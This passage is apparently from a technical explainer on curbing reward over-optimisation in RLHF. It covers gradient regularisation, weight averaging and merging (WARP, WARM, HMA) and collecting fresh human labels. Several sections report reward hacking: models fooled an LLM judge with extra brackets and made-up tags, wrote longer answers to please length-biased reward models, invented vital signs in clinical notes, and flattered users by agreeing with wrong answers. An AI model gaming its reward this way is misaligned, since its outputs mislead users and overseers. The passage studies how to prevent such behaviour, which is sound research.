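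These comparisons are good evidence that the gain depends on how the policy moves during training, since the theoretical optimum is the same in each case. However, they come from one model on one task, and the judge was another reward model.

### Flat optima and reward accuracy

The proposed explanation is that resets lead the policy to *flat* optima, where small changes to its weights barely reduce the reward. After each reset in the Pythia run, the gradient first grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model's predictions about the policy's current responses became more accurate. The next round could then start with a more reliable reward model, which is why each round continues after the reward stops rising. Longer rounds gave better results but took more compute.

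Their theoretical argument links flatness to accuracy. Keeping gradients small favours flat optima in the space of weights, where similar responses tend to receive similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar responses, then when two near-identical responses receive very different proxy rewards, at least one of those rewards must be wrong.

The last step has a formula. Call two responses similar if they are within a distance δ of each other, and suppose that their true rewards then differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

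2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

For example, if the true scores of similar responses differ by at most 0.5 points but the proxy scores of 10% of pairs differ by more than 3 points, the excess loss is at least 0.022. This error is certain, but small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing randomly between two responses. Flattening the optimum reduces P and removes this source of error, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the error from other sources.

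The proof also assumes conditions that language models don't meet. It treats responses as points in a continuous space, has the policy sample them from a normal distribution of fixed width, and requires the proxy reward to vary smoothly. Language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of distance between two texts. Even the assumption about the true reward may fail, because in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

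### Gradient regularisation without a reference model

If flat optima are what matters, training can aim for them directly. *Gradient regularisation* replaces the KL penalty with a charge on the size of the gradient, so training maximises

J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the charge. To estimate the effect of this charge, the method calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again for the same responses. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost was minor.

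Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the preference labels and the final judgements. The table gives win rates against reference answers for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
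| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation had the best result at each model size, but its lead was wide only for the largest model. Reference resets were no better than a fixed reference overall, so their large gains in summarisation did not carry over. When the researchers repeated the 1.5B experiment with new SFT and reward models, resets won in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

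The differences were much larger when the reward was easy to exploit. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, the researchers replaced the exact check of the final answer with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. This judge received the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

| | 0.5B, exact check | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, exact check | 1.5B, model as judge |
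|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the 1.5B model almost stopped solving problems. Models added extra brackets and made-up tags that fooled the judge. A KL penalty towards the original model prevented most of the damage, which is a strong argument for keeping one when a model supplies the reward. When an exact check supplied the reward, the same penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. The researchers did not tune β in these experiments, so a better value might narrow the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularisation.

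These results weaken the case for relying mainly on closeness to a reference model to protect against a flawed reward, since a method with no reference did better in both settings. But the experiments measured performance on the training task and did not test whether the model lost abilities that the reward leaves out, such as translation or general knowledge. A flat optimum may not preserve those abilities.

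Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also warn that a region of the reward can be both flat and wrong. Gradient regularisation might steer the policy into it, and with no reference model in the objective, nothing would pull the policy back. The small gradient there would be a false sign that training was going well. They did not observe this and know of no reward with such a region. A general preference for longer answers could plausibly create one, because it would give similar answers similar scores while favouring the wrong ones.

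## Averaging a trained model's weights with its starting point

A developer can also train the policy as usual, then average its final weights with its starting weights to bring it closer to the original model. This produces a single network of the same size and requires no further training. Unlike Elastic Reset, which averages the weights that one run passes through, the methods in this section average finished models, either with their starting point or with one another.

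### Why two networks can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Take a tiny network that computes

a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x).

With w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), the output equals x for every input. Swapping the two hidden units gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. But if we average these two sets of weights, every weight is zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Two large networks trained from different random weights are likely to arrange many of their units differently.

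Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly avoid this problem, because each unit keeps roughly the role it already had. *USA* (2026), which trains language agents so that they merge well, attributes the success of merging to such models' tendency to lie in one connected region of low loss. The relevant property is *linear mode connectivity*, which holds if every network on the straight line between two models performs about as well as those two, or better.

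This is an empirical regularity, so it isn't guaranteed, and it becomes less likely as the models' weights move apart. Reinforcement learning seems to move them very little. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) compared separately trained policies and found that the angle between their full sets of weights was close to zero. However, *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) points out that researchers have developed explanations of merging almost entirely on models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

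The idea of averaging a model with its starting point comes from image recognition, where Wortsman and colleagues used it in WiSE-FT (2022) to preserve a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

### Between the starting model and the trained one

Interpolation towards the initialisation sets the weights to

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ₀ + η · θ,

where θ₀ is the starting model and θ the trained one. An η of 0 gives the starting model, and an η of 1 gives the trained model. Reward and KL divergence normally both rise as η grows. A developer can test many values of η on one pair of models, whereas each new β requires another training run.

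A simplified calculation shows how this relates to the KL penalty. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the logits change in a straight line as the weights do, interpolation averages log probabilities:

π_η(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − η) · π(y)^η.

Suppose that training with penalty β had reached its optimum, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting this gives

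π_η ∝ π_ref · exp(η r/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/η. Interpolating halfway back therefore has the same effect as doubling β.

In the earlier three-response example, moving the β = 0.5 policy halfway back to the reference cuts the exploit's share from 88% to 8.9% and raises the average true value from −0.79 to 0.40, the same values as at β = 1. The share falls sharply because the exploit had tiny odds under the reference, and averaging log probabilities moves its log odds halfway back to that level.

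By the same calculation, every interpolated policy in this idealised case is one that a larger β would have produced, so interpolation does not improve the reward–KL frontier. If averaging outperforms a KL penalty in an experiment, either training stopped short of its optimum or the network did not behave as the idealised case assumes. Both are likely, since a response consists of many token choices and real networks are not linear.

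Ramé and colleagues use a different approximation, in which interpolating the weights averages the probabilities. The KL divergence of the interpolated policy is then at most η times that of the trained policy. The choice matters a great deal for exploits. If probabilities averaged in the three-response example, the halfway policy would still give the exploit 44% of the time and have a true value of −0.25.

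In their measurements on Google's Gemma 7B model, the KL divergence fell at least in proportion to η, while the reward fell more slowly. At η = 0.5, a policy that behaves this way keeps at least half of the reward gained and at most half of the KL divergence. The researchers observed the slower loss of reward in these measurements and then assumed it in their proof.

### Averaging compared with other ways to limit forgetting

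Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested whether averaging preserves abilities better than other methods. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations with ChatGPT, then trained it on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Most of their experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each of ten rounds, the current model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They measured the alignment tax on three groups of tasks:

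- Common sense: four multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA).
- Reading comprehension: SQuAD and DROP, where Ouyang and colleagues had also found losses.
- Translation: French to English.

As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily. Common sense improved at first and then declined too.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on the distance between the trained and starting weights, low-rank updates (which restrict training to a small set of added parameters) and distillation from the starting model. They also included a moving-average method, which they credit to the Elastic Reset paper but describe without mentioning resets. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. At a given reward, averaging preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than nearly all the other methods.

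Replaying pretraining data, as InstructGPT's developers did, was a stronger alternative to averaging. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as many replayed tokens as alignment tokens. The replayed tokens numbered about 1.6 billion, little more than 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so they may have included very little text relevant to some abilities. Many developers who start from someone else's model can't use replay because they have no access to its pretraining data.

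The comparison with the KL penalty used PPO with penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved much more ability at the same reward. This is evidence that real training departs from the idealised case, in which the two methods are equivalent.

Part of averaging's advantage may come from PPO's instability. Over more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues found that penalties below 0.05 made the model collapse before it reached its highest reward. They reported the best of three runs and restarted training from earlier checkpoints after collapses. They also drew the frontier from only three values of β. Since PPO needed a penalty of at least 0.05 to train well, the model they averaged had presumably been trained with one too. The experiment therefore supports adding averaging to a KL penalty more clearly than replacing the penalty with averaging.

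Like the Elastic Reset experiments, these comparisons rely on the researchers' own reward model, so they can't show whether averaging reduces exploitation of that reward model.

### Different amounts of averaging in different layers

Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of features that two models use. In their simplified classifier, each model relies on n features, any of which may fail. When two models perform similar tasks, averaging lets the combined model use the features of both. This improves its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(2n / (n + n₀)), where n₀ is the number of features the models share. The improvement is 41% if they share no features, 15% if they share half, and zero if they share all of them. When the tasks are unrelated, one model's features don't help with the other's task.

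The lower layers of a language model represent words and simple patterns that almost every task needs, so the theory predicts that averaging those layers will help most. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the lowest block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO. These results match the theory's specific prediction, although a theory of one-layer classifiers can't establish why this happens in a deep network.

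Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), a layer-wise method, gives each block of layers its own averaging ratio while keeping the mean ratio fixed. It chooses the ratios that make the averaged model most likely to produce about 2,000 of the trained model's highest-scoring responses. Three blocks worked better than six or nine. With more ratios to adjust, HMA raised the reward further, but the model lost some reading comprehension.

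They also applied HMA to two 7-billion-parameter chatbots trained with DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | Win rate | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
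| with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved slightly. The larger gain in win rate corresponds to about ten of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The result still matters because the averaging recovered abilities without reducing quality as judged by GPT-4, a judge it did not optimise for.

Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2. By their formula this is the trained model's share, so the averaged model would keep only a fifth of what training changed. It seems surprising that this doesn't reduce reward, and the figure may be the starting model's share instead. A developer should test both ends of the range before adopting 0.2.

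### How WARP merges policies

Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined interpolation with two other kinds of averaging. Their method, Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies (WARP), repeats four steps:

1. Start several copies of the same model and train each one separately with reinforcement learning. Each copy has a KL penalty towards an exponential moving average of its own weights.
2. Merge the trained copies into one policy by spherical interpolation.
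3. Interpolate from the merged policy back towards the model that the copies started from, usually with η = 0.3.
4. Use the result as the starting model for the next round.

The copies differ only in the order they receive the prompts. In the experiments, β was 0.1 and the moving average moved 1% of the way toward the current weights at each step. The moving anchor let the reward keep rising after runs with a fixed reference had levelled off.

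Spherical interpolation works on each copy's *task vector*, the difference δ between its trained weights and its starting weights. For two copies whose task vectors form an angle Ω, the merged weights are

θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂,

where λ = 0.5 gives both copies equal weight. The method does this separately for each of the model's 28 layers.

The angle between the task vectors was close to 90° in the Gemma experiments, even though the copies were trained on the same data with the same reward. Plain averaging multiplies each task vector by 0.5, which leaves the merged policy only 71% as far from the start as either copy. Spherical interpolation multiplies each by 0.71 and keeps the full distance. As a result, plain averaging mainly lowered the KL divergence, while spherical interpolation raised the reward above that of either copy, with a slightly higher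 KL divergence.

Interpolating the merged policy back towards the starting point then produced a better reward–KL frontier than the training runs had followed. Merging up to five copies improved the frontier further. The gain was much smaller with only one copy, so most of the benefit depended on merging separate runs first.

The value of η sets how much of each round's progress carries over to the next. A second round that started from η = 0.5 did better at high KL divergences, while one that started from η = 0.3 did better below about 65 nats. Even with η = 0.3, the policy gradually moves away from the SFT model, because each round starts further from it than the last. Later rounds reached higher rewards and higher KL divergences, as happens with reference resets.

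Training with WARP takes a lot of computation. Each round used two copies, each trained for 9,000 steps in the first round and 7,000 in each of the next two. The third-round model therefore took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as a single 9,000-step run. Training the copies in parallel saves time but not computation. The merged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

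### What the Gemma results measure

Most of WARP's results are scores from the same reward model used to train the policies. Ramé and colleagues had trained with the largest reward model available to them, so they had no larger one to provide a gold reward.

They do report two other kinds of evidence. The first is a set of side-by-side comparisons with open models from Mistral. An answer scores 1.5 if it is much better, 1 if it is better, 0.5 if it is slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative scores for worse answers.

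| | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's own release) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Single run with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The second and third rows give the fairest test of merging because they share a training method. Against Mistral 7B v2, one round of WARP added 0.07 points, equivalent to one comparison in seven changing from a tie to a slight preference. The paper does not identify the judges, but the evaluation method it cites uses a language model as the judge, so the table may contain no human opinions.

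The scores stopped improving after the third round, while the reward–KL frontier kept improving in rounds four and five, though by less each time. This could be a sign of over-optimisation. The differences are too small to be sure, but they are a reason to stop after the third round.

The other evidence comes from standard benchmarks, where WARP's third-round model did better than Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six:

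| | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These scores do not depend on the reward model, and they make it unlikely that WARP's gain in reward came with a large loss of ability. We can't tell from them how much merging contributed, because Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separately trained release and the comparison includes neither WARP's own SFT model nor a single run with the same amount of computation.

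Ramé and colleagues also measured diversity by comparing pairs of answers that a policy gave to the same prompt. The answers became more alike as the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model grew. Interpolating back towards the SFT model lowers the divergence and restores some diversity, but it also lowers the reward somewhat.

### Errors that separate runs share

Merging can remove some errors but not others. The table below shows the strength of three habits after training and after each kind of merge, for two separately trained policies whose task vectors are at 90° to each other. The values hold if changes to the weights have roughly additive effects on behaviour.

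| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Plain average | Spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit that both runs learn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Habit that only run 1 learns | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Opposite habits | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Merging the policies from separate runs shrinks or cancels quirks that arose by chance, such as an odd phrase that one run happened to reinforce. A behavior that the reward model scores highly appears in every run, so it survives the merge, and spherical interpolation makes it stronger than in the separate policies. This applies to exploits as well as real improvements, because every copy was trained against the same reward model.

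Under this approximation, interpolating back towards the starting weights weakens all of these habits, good or bad, by the same factor. Like a KL penalty, it also preserves any fault the starting model already had.

WARP's experiments fit this account. Averaging four checkpoints from the last third of a single run brought no improvement, presumably because they shared that run's quirks as well as its exploits. Merging separate runs helped, but the policies wrote longer answers as training went on, which is a common way to exploit reward models that prefer length. The third-round model wrote longer answers than the first-round model at the same KL divergence, so repeated merging had not removed the exploit and may have strengthened it.

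Ramé and colleagues reduced the problem by training one policy with a length penalty of 0.0005 points per token and merging it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and had a better reward–KL frontier. Merging could weaken the tendency to write long answers because the two runs no longer shared an incentive to do so. This method requires developers to know beforehand that length is the problem.

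An earlier method, *WARM* (2024), averages reward models instead of policies. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights. On a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, as judged by a language model. Different reward models make partly different mistakes, and averaging shrinks those mistakes, so the policy has less to exploit.

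The averaged model also learned fewer false labels when the researchers deliberately reversed some of the training labels. It learned fewer than an ensemble, which keeps the reward models separate and averages their scores. An example with a two-layer network suggests why. Suppose one run in five learns to detect an accidental feature in its first layer and reward it in its second. An ensemble keeps a fifth of that feature's effect. Averaging the weights reduces each layer's contribution to a fifth, so only a twenty-fifth of the effect remains. A feature that all five runs learn keeps its full effect under both methods.

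That last point also limits WARM. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too. All the models learned from the same comparisons, so each contains any preference in the data that is out of date or that the labellers did not really hold. Averaging more models makes the result more consistent but adds no new information about what people want.

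### Merging after reinforcement learning

Methods developed for supervised models do not always carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. One earlier rule sets the interpolation weight from the angle between two task vectors, as

η = 2 cos Ω / (1 + cos Ω).

This gives 0.67 at 60°, a typical angle for supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues measured angles of nearly 90°, where it gives a value close to zero and discards almost everything the policies learned. They suspect the angles differ because reinforcement learning trains each policy on its own responses, whereas supervised runs all imitate the same answers.

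Merging more models also brings diminishing returns. *USA* cites work from 2025 in which the first few specialised models supplied most of the benefit. It also notes that most merging methods can only work with changes that training has already made, for example by dropping small changes or settling conflicts where one model raised a weight and another lowered it. *USA* instead adjusts each model's training so that its changes combine better with those of the other models.

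Lin and colleagues tried a method that tunes the merging ratios on a single task and found that it did not prevent forgetting on other tasks. Any developer who chooses η using one benchmark faces the same problem.

Averaging can also improve a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging the tuned model with the pretrained one restored calibration while maintaining or improving accuracy. The averaging of log probabilities may explain the improved calibration. If the pretrained model gives an answer a probability of 70% and the tuned model gives it 99%, the halfway model gives it about 94%. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, also lowers confidence but can't make the answers more accurate.

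When a developer merges a safe chatbot with specialised models, the average may lose some of the chatbot's safe behaviour. *AlignMerge* (2025) estimates which directions in the space of weights most affect that behaviour and penalises movement along them. It also adds a penalty if the merged model falls below a chosen alignment score. This anchor is more selective than a single value of η, but somebody has to supply the measure of alignment, and the merged model can still lose any safe behaviour that the measure leaves out.

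## Collecting new human judgements on the policy's current outputs

Penalties, resets and averaging all use models that the developer already has, so they don't show whether people like what the policy writes now. In human re-anchoring, the developer collects people's judgements of the policy's current responses, then retrains the reward model, or the policy itself, on those judgements.

### One round of re-anchoring

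Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure that Anthropic used for a chatbot with 52 billion parameters:

1. Train a policy against the current reward model.
2. Have people talk to that policy. At each turn they see two responses and choose the better one.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model on all of them.
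4. Train a new policy against the new reward model, then go back to step 2.

Each round trains a fresh policy instead of continuing to train the last one. As with reference resets, a penalty for moving away from the last policy would help preserve any exploit it had learned. It also makes sense to keep the old comparisons, because the fresh policy starts out producing ordinary responses, and the rewards for those must be accurate too.

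The new comparisons include human judgements of responses that the starting model almost never gave, and no reference model can supply those judgements. If the starting model produces a response once in a thousand times, that response appears in about one of every 500 labelled pairs, but labellers see it often once training has made it common.

### The three-response example with a corrected reward

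In the earlier example, the reward model gives the exploit 5 points, although its true value is −1. The good answer's reward and true value are both 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rewards imply that people will choose the exploit over the good answer σ(5 − 1) = 98% of the time. If people's choices followed the true values, they would choose it σ(−1 − 1) = 12% of the time. A few dozen comparisons between the two responses would reveal an error that large, and retraining on them would lower the exploit's reward until the predictions matched the choices.

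The developer needs pairs in which one response is the exploit and the other is not. The policy trained at β = 0.5 gives the exploit 88% of the time, so in 78 of 100 pairs both of its responses are exploits, and comparing them doesn't show how exploits rank against other answers. Only 21 of 100 pairs are useful, compared with 88 of 100 if one response comes from this policy and the other from the starting model. Bai and colleagues had a related worry, that training would make the policy's responses too uniform to yield varied data, so they gave labellers several versions of the policy at once.

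Suppose that the new labels correct the exploit's reward from 5 to −1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/0.5):

- good answer: 0.30 × e² = 2.2167
- plain answer: 0.699 × e⁰ = 0.6990
- exploit: 0.001 × e⁻² = 0.0001

These add up to Z = 2.916. Dividing by Z gives 76.0% good answers, 24.0% plain ones and 0.005% exploits, so the average true value is 0.76. The log ratio of policy to reference is r/β − log Z for every response, so the KL divergence is 0.76/0.5 − log 2.916 = 1.52 − 1.07 = 0.45 nats.

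With the uncorrected reward, the policy at β = 1 was about as far from the reference (0.43 nats), but its true value was only 0.40. The reference scores 0.30, so the correction raises the gain over the reference from 0.10 to 0.46 at nearly the same distance. No choice of β raised the true value above 0.43 with the uncorrected reward.

The correction doesn't have to be exact. This table keeps β at 0.5 and varies the reward that the exploit ends up with:

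| Exploit's reward after relabelling | Exploit's share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no correction) | 88.3% | −0.79 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.73 |
| 1 (same as the good answer) | 0.3% | 0.76 |
| −1 (fully corrected) | 0.005% | 0.76 |

If labellers cannot tell the exploit from a good answer, the KL penalty keeps the exploit rare, because it was rare under the reference model. The exploit becomes common again if labellers clearly prefer it. A reward of 3 corresponds to people choosing the exploit over the good answer 88% of the time.

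### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

The practice began outside language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Labelling, reward training and reinforcement learning ran at the same time. People gave labels more often at first than later, so that the agent had a usable reward early on and some labels were left for behaviour it developed afterwards.

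Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every label at the start, with poor results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going endlessly. This comparison used labels calculated from the true game score, so human error can't explain the failure.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied continuous labelling to GPT-2. They trained the reward model before reinforcement learning started and retrained it 19 times during training, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. To test whether fresh labels mattered, they trained other policies using the same number of labels, all collected on the original model's outputs.

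The benefit of fresh labels depended on the task. When policies were trained to summarise Reddit posts with 60,000 labels of either kind, labellers preferred the one with fresh labels in 64% of comparisons according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. For news articles, the figure was 65%. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels of either kind worked equally well. However, on Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large.

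Ziegler and colleagues advised against continuous labelling. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's choices. They recommended working in batches, where they would collect labels, train the reward model, and then train the policy with the reward model frozen before collecting more labels.

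Bai and colleagues worked this way, updating their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Their helpfulness data came from three sources:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model
- 52,000 comparisons of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16
- 22,000 comparisons of responses from the successive RLHF policies

To separate the effect of fresh labels from that of more labels, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the 44,000 original comparisons and another on an equal mixture of the three sources, of the same total size. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy. This is the best evidence in the paper that the origin of labels matters as well as their number. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels on RLHF policies, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-several sampling. Bai and colleagues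 also suspect that their labellers improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

Meta repeated the process on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open chatbot, describes collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches while training five successive versions of the chatbot. The developers considered it important to collect comparisons of the latest version's responses before training the next version, to keep the reward model accurate. They also kept a weak KL penalty towards the original policy, with β between 0.005 and 0.01.

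| | When people labelled | Number of labels | Reward model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Throughout training | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Continuously |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Throughout training | Up to 60,000 per summarisation task | 19 times |
| Bai and colleagues | Between training runs | 22,000 on RLHF policies | About weekly |
| *Llama 2* | In weekly batches | 1.4 million | As batches arrived |

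None of these projects compared different intervals between rounds. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds with an agent that builds towers on request, and treats the best way to alternate training and labelling as an open question.

Disagreement between two reward models can help a developer decide when to stop training and collect new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against the first model and tracked its score under the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first rose above the second. This check needs no new labels, but it can't detect errors that both halves of the data produce. Labellers' preferences for the policies also differed from the reward models' predictions, so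 the check can't replace asking people.

### What a comparison costs

The price of human judgements depends mostly on how long each one takes. Christiano and colleagues' labellers needed three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, compared with $25 for the training run's computing.

Human judgements take time to collect because people have to read the outputs. In a 2024 experiment on whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers paid $1.50 to $3 per judgement about a long passage and $1 to $9 per judgement about a computer program. At $1.50 each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost $2.1 million. Each round of new judgements also requires another training run.

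Language models can take over much of the judging, as one did in DeepSeek-V3.2's training. People then label only a small sample of the policy's responses and use those labels to correct the judge.

Dandapanthula and colleagues study how to do this for clinical notes, where a doctor's review is expensive. They had no doctors to review thousands of notes, so they also used GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, as the reviewer. As with a gold reward model, researchers can't tell from its scores alone where they differ from what people want.

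### Where to spend scarce labels

If a developer can afford only a few labels, it matters which responses people label. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which starts from the question of where training could go. Let C be the largest factor by which any policy that training might plausibly produce could give a response more often than it appears among the labelled ones. Let V be the variance, across the labelled distribution, of the error that remains in the corrected reward. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

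(1 / 2β) · C · V,

where both policies are scored by the true reward minus the KL penalty. C is huge if training can make a response common but the labelled sample hardly ever includes it.

To minimise C, they first specify how wrong the judge might be, which sets a range of possible rewards. For each response, they take the highest probability that the optimal policy could give it under any reward in that range. They then rescale these probabilities to sum to one, which gives the envelope. By a theorem from coding theory, no other distribution has a smaller worst-case C.

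In the three-response example, suppose the developer allows for errors of up to 6 points, the size of the actual error. At β = 0.5, the optimised policy could then give any one of the three responses almost every time, so the envelope assigns each a third of the labels and C is about 3. If the labels were on the starting model's responses instead, C would be about 1,000, because only one in a thousand of those is an exploit. If they were on responses from the policy already optimised against the faulty reward, C would be about 36, because that policy gives the plain answer less than 3% of the time.

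With a real language model, the developer optimises a policy against the uncorrected judge, samples responses from it, and filters them so that responses the policy gives rarely are more likely to be kept. The sampling step requires no retraining. For long texts, however, every exact wording is extremely improbable. Unless the developer allows for very large errors, the filter keeps all responses with nearly the same probability, and envelope sampling becomes almost the same as labelling the optimised policy's outputs.

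Dandapanthula and colleagues tested three sources of labels on two tasks. In the first task, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge's rubric rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as pulse and temperature, so training against it encouraged the model to invent them. To correct this, a language model read only eight labelled notes, along with their scores from the judge and from GPT-5.6 Terra, and rewrote the rubric. The version it produced from envelope samples gives no points for vital signs if a note contains a made-up set of numbers.

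The second task tested flattery. The model chose between a right answer and a wrong one that the user had suggested, and the judge was told to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. In this case, the researchers calculated the optimal policy without training.

| Source of the labelled responses | Notes with severe fabrications (of 192) | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Wrong answers after 256 labels |
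|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29 | 0.589 | 33.5% |
| Policy optimised against the judge | 1 | 0.680 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from labelling the optimised policy's outputs, as ordinary re-anchoring does. The envelope's extra step helped with the flattery task but did not clearly change the quality of the clinical notes, where 17 of the 24 notes selected by the two methods were the same. Simulations suggest that the extra step matters more when a judge overrates several kinds of response by different amounts. The optimised policy then concentrates on the most overrated kind, so labels on its outputs do not correct the judge's ratings of the other kinds.

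The flattery task also shows how wasteful it can be to label the starting model's outputs. Covering both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 random draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model. The ratio is close to 1/0.031, as the theory predicts when bad answers make up 3.1% of the starting model's output.

These results are promising for anyone with a small budget for experts, but no person labelled anything in either experiment. The guarantee also depends on the developer's guess about how wrong the judge might be, which they usually can't check.

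### Labellers who disagree

Human labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the hired labellers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so choosing at random would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on cheerful stories and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts.

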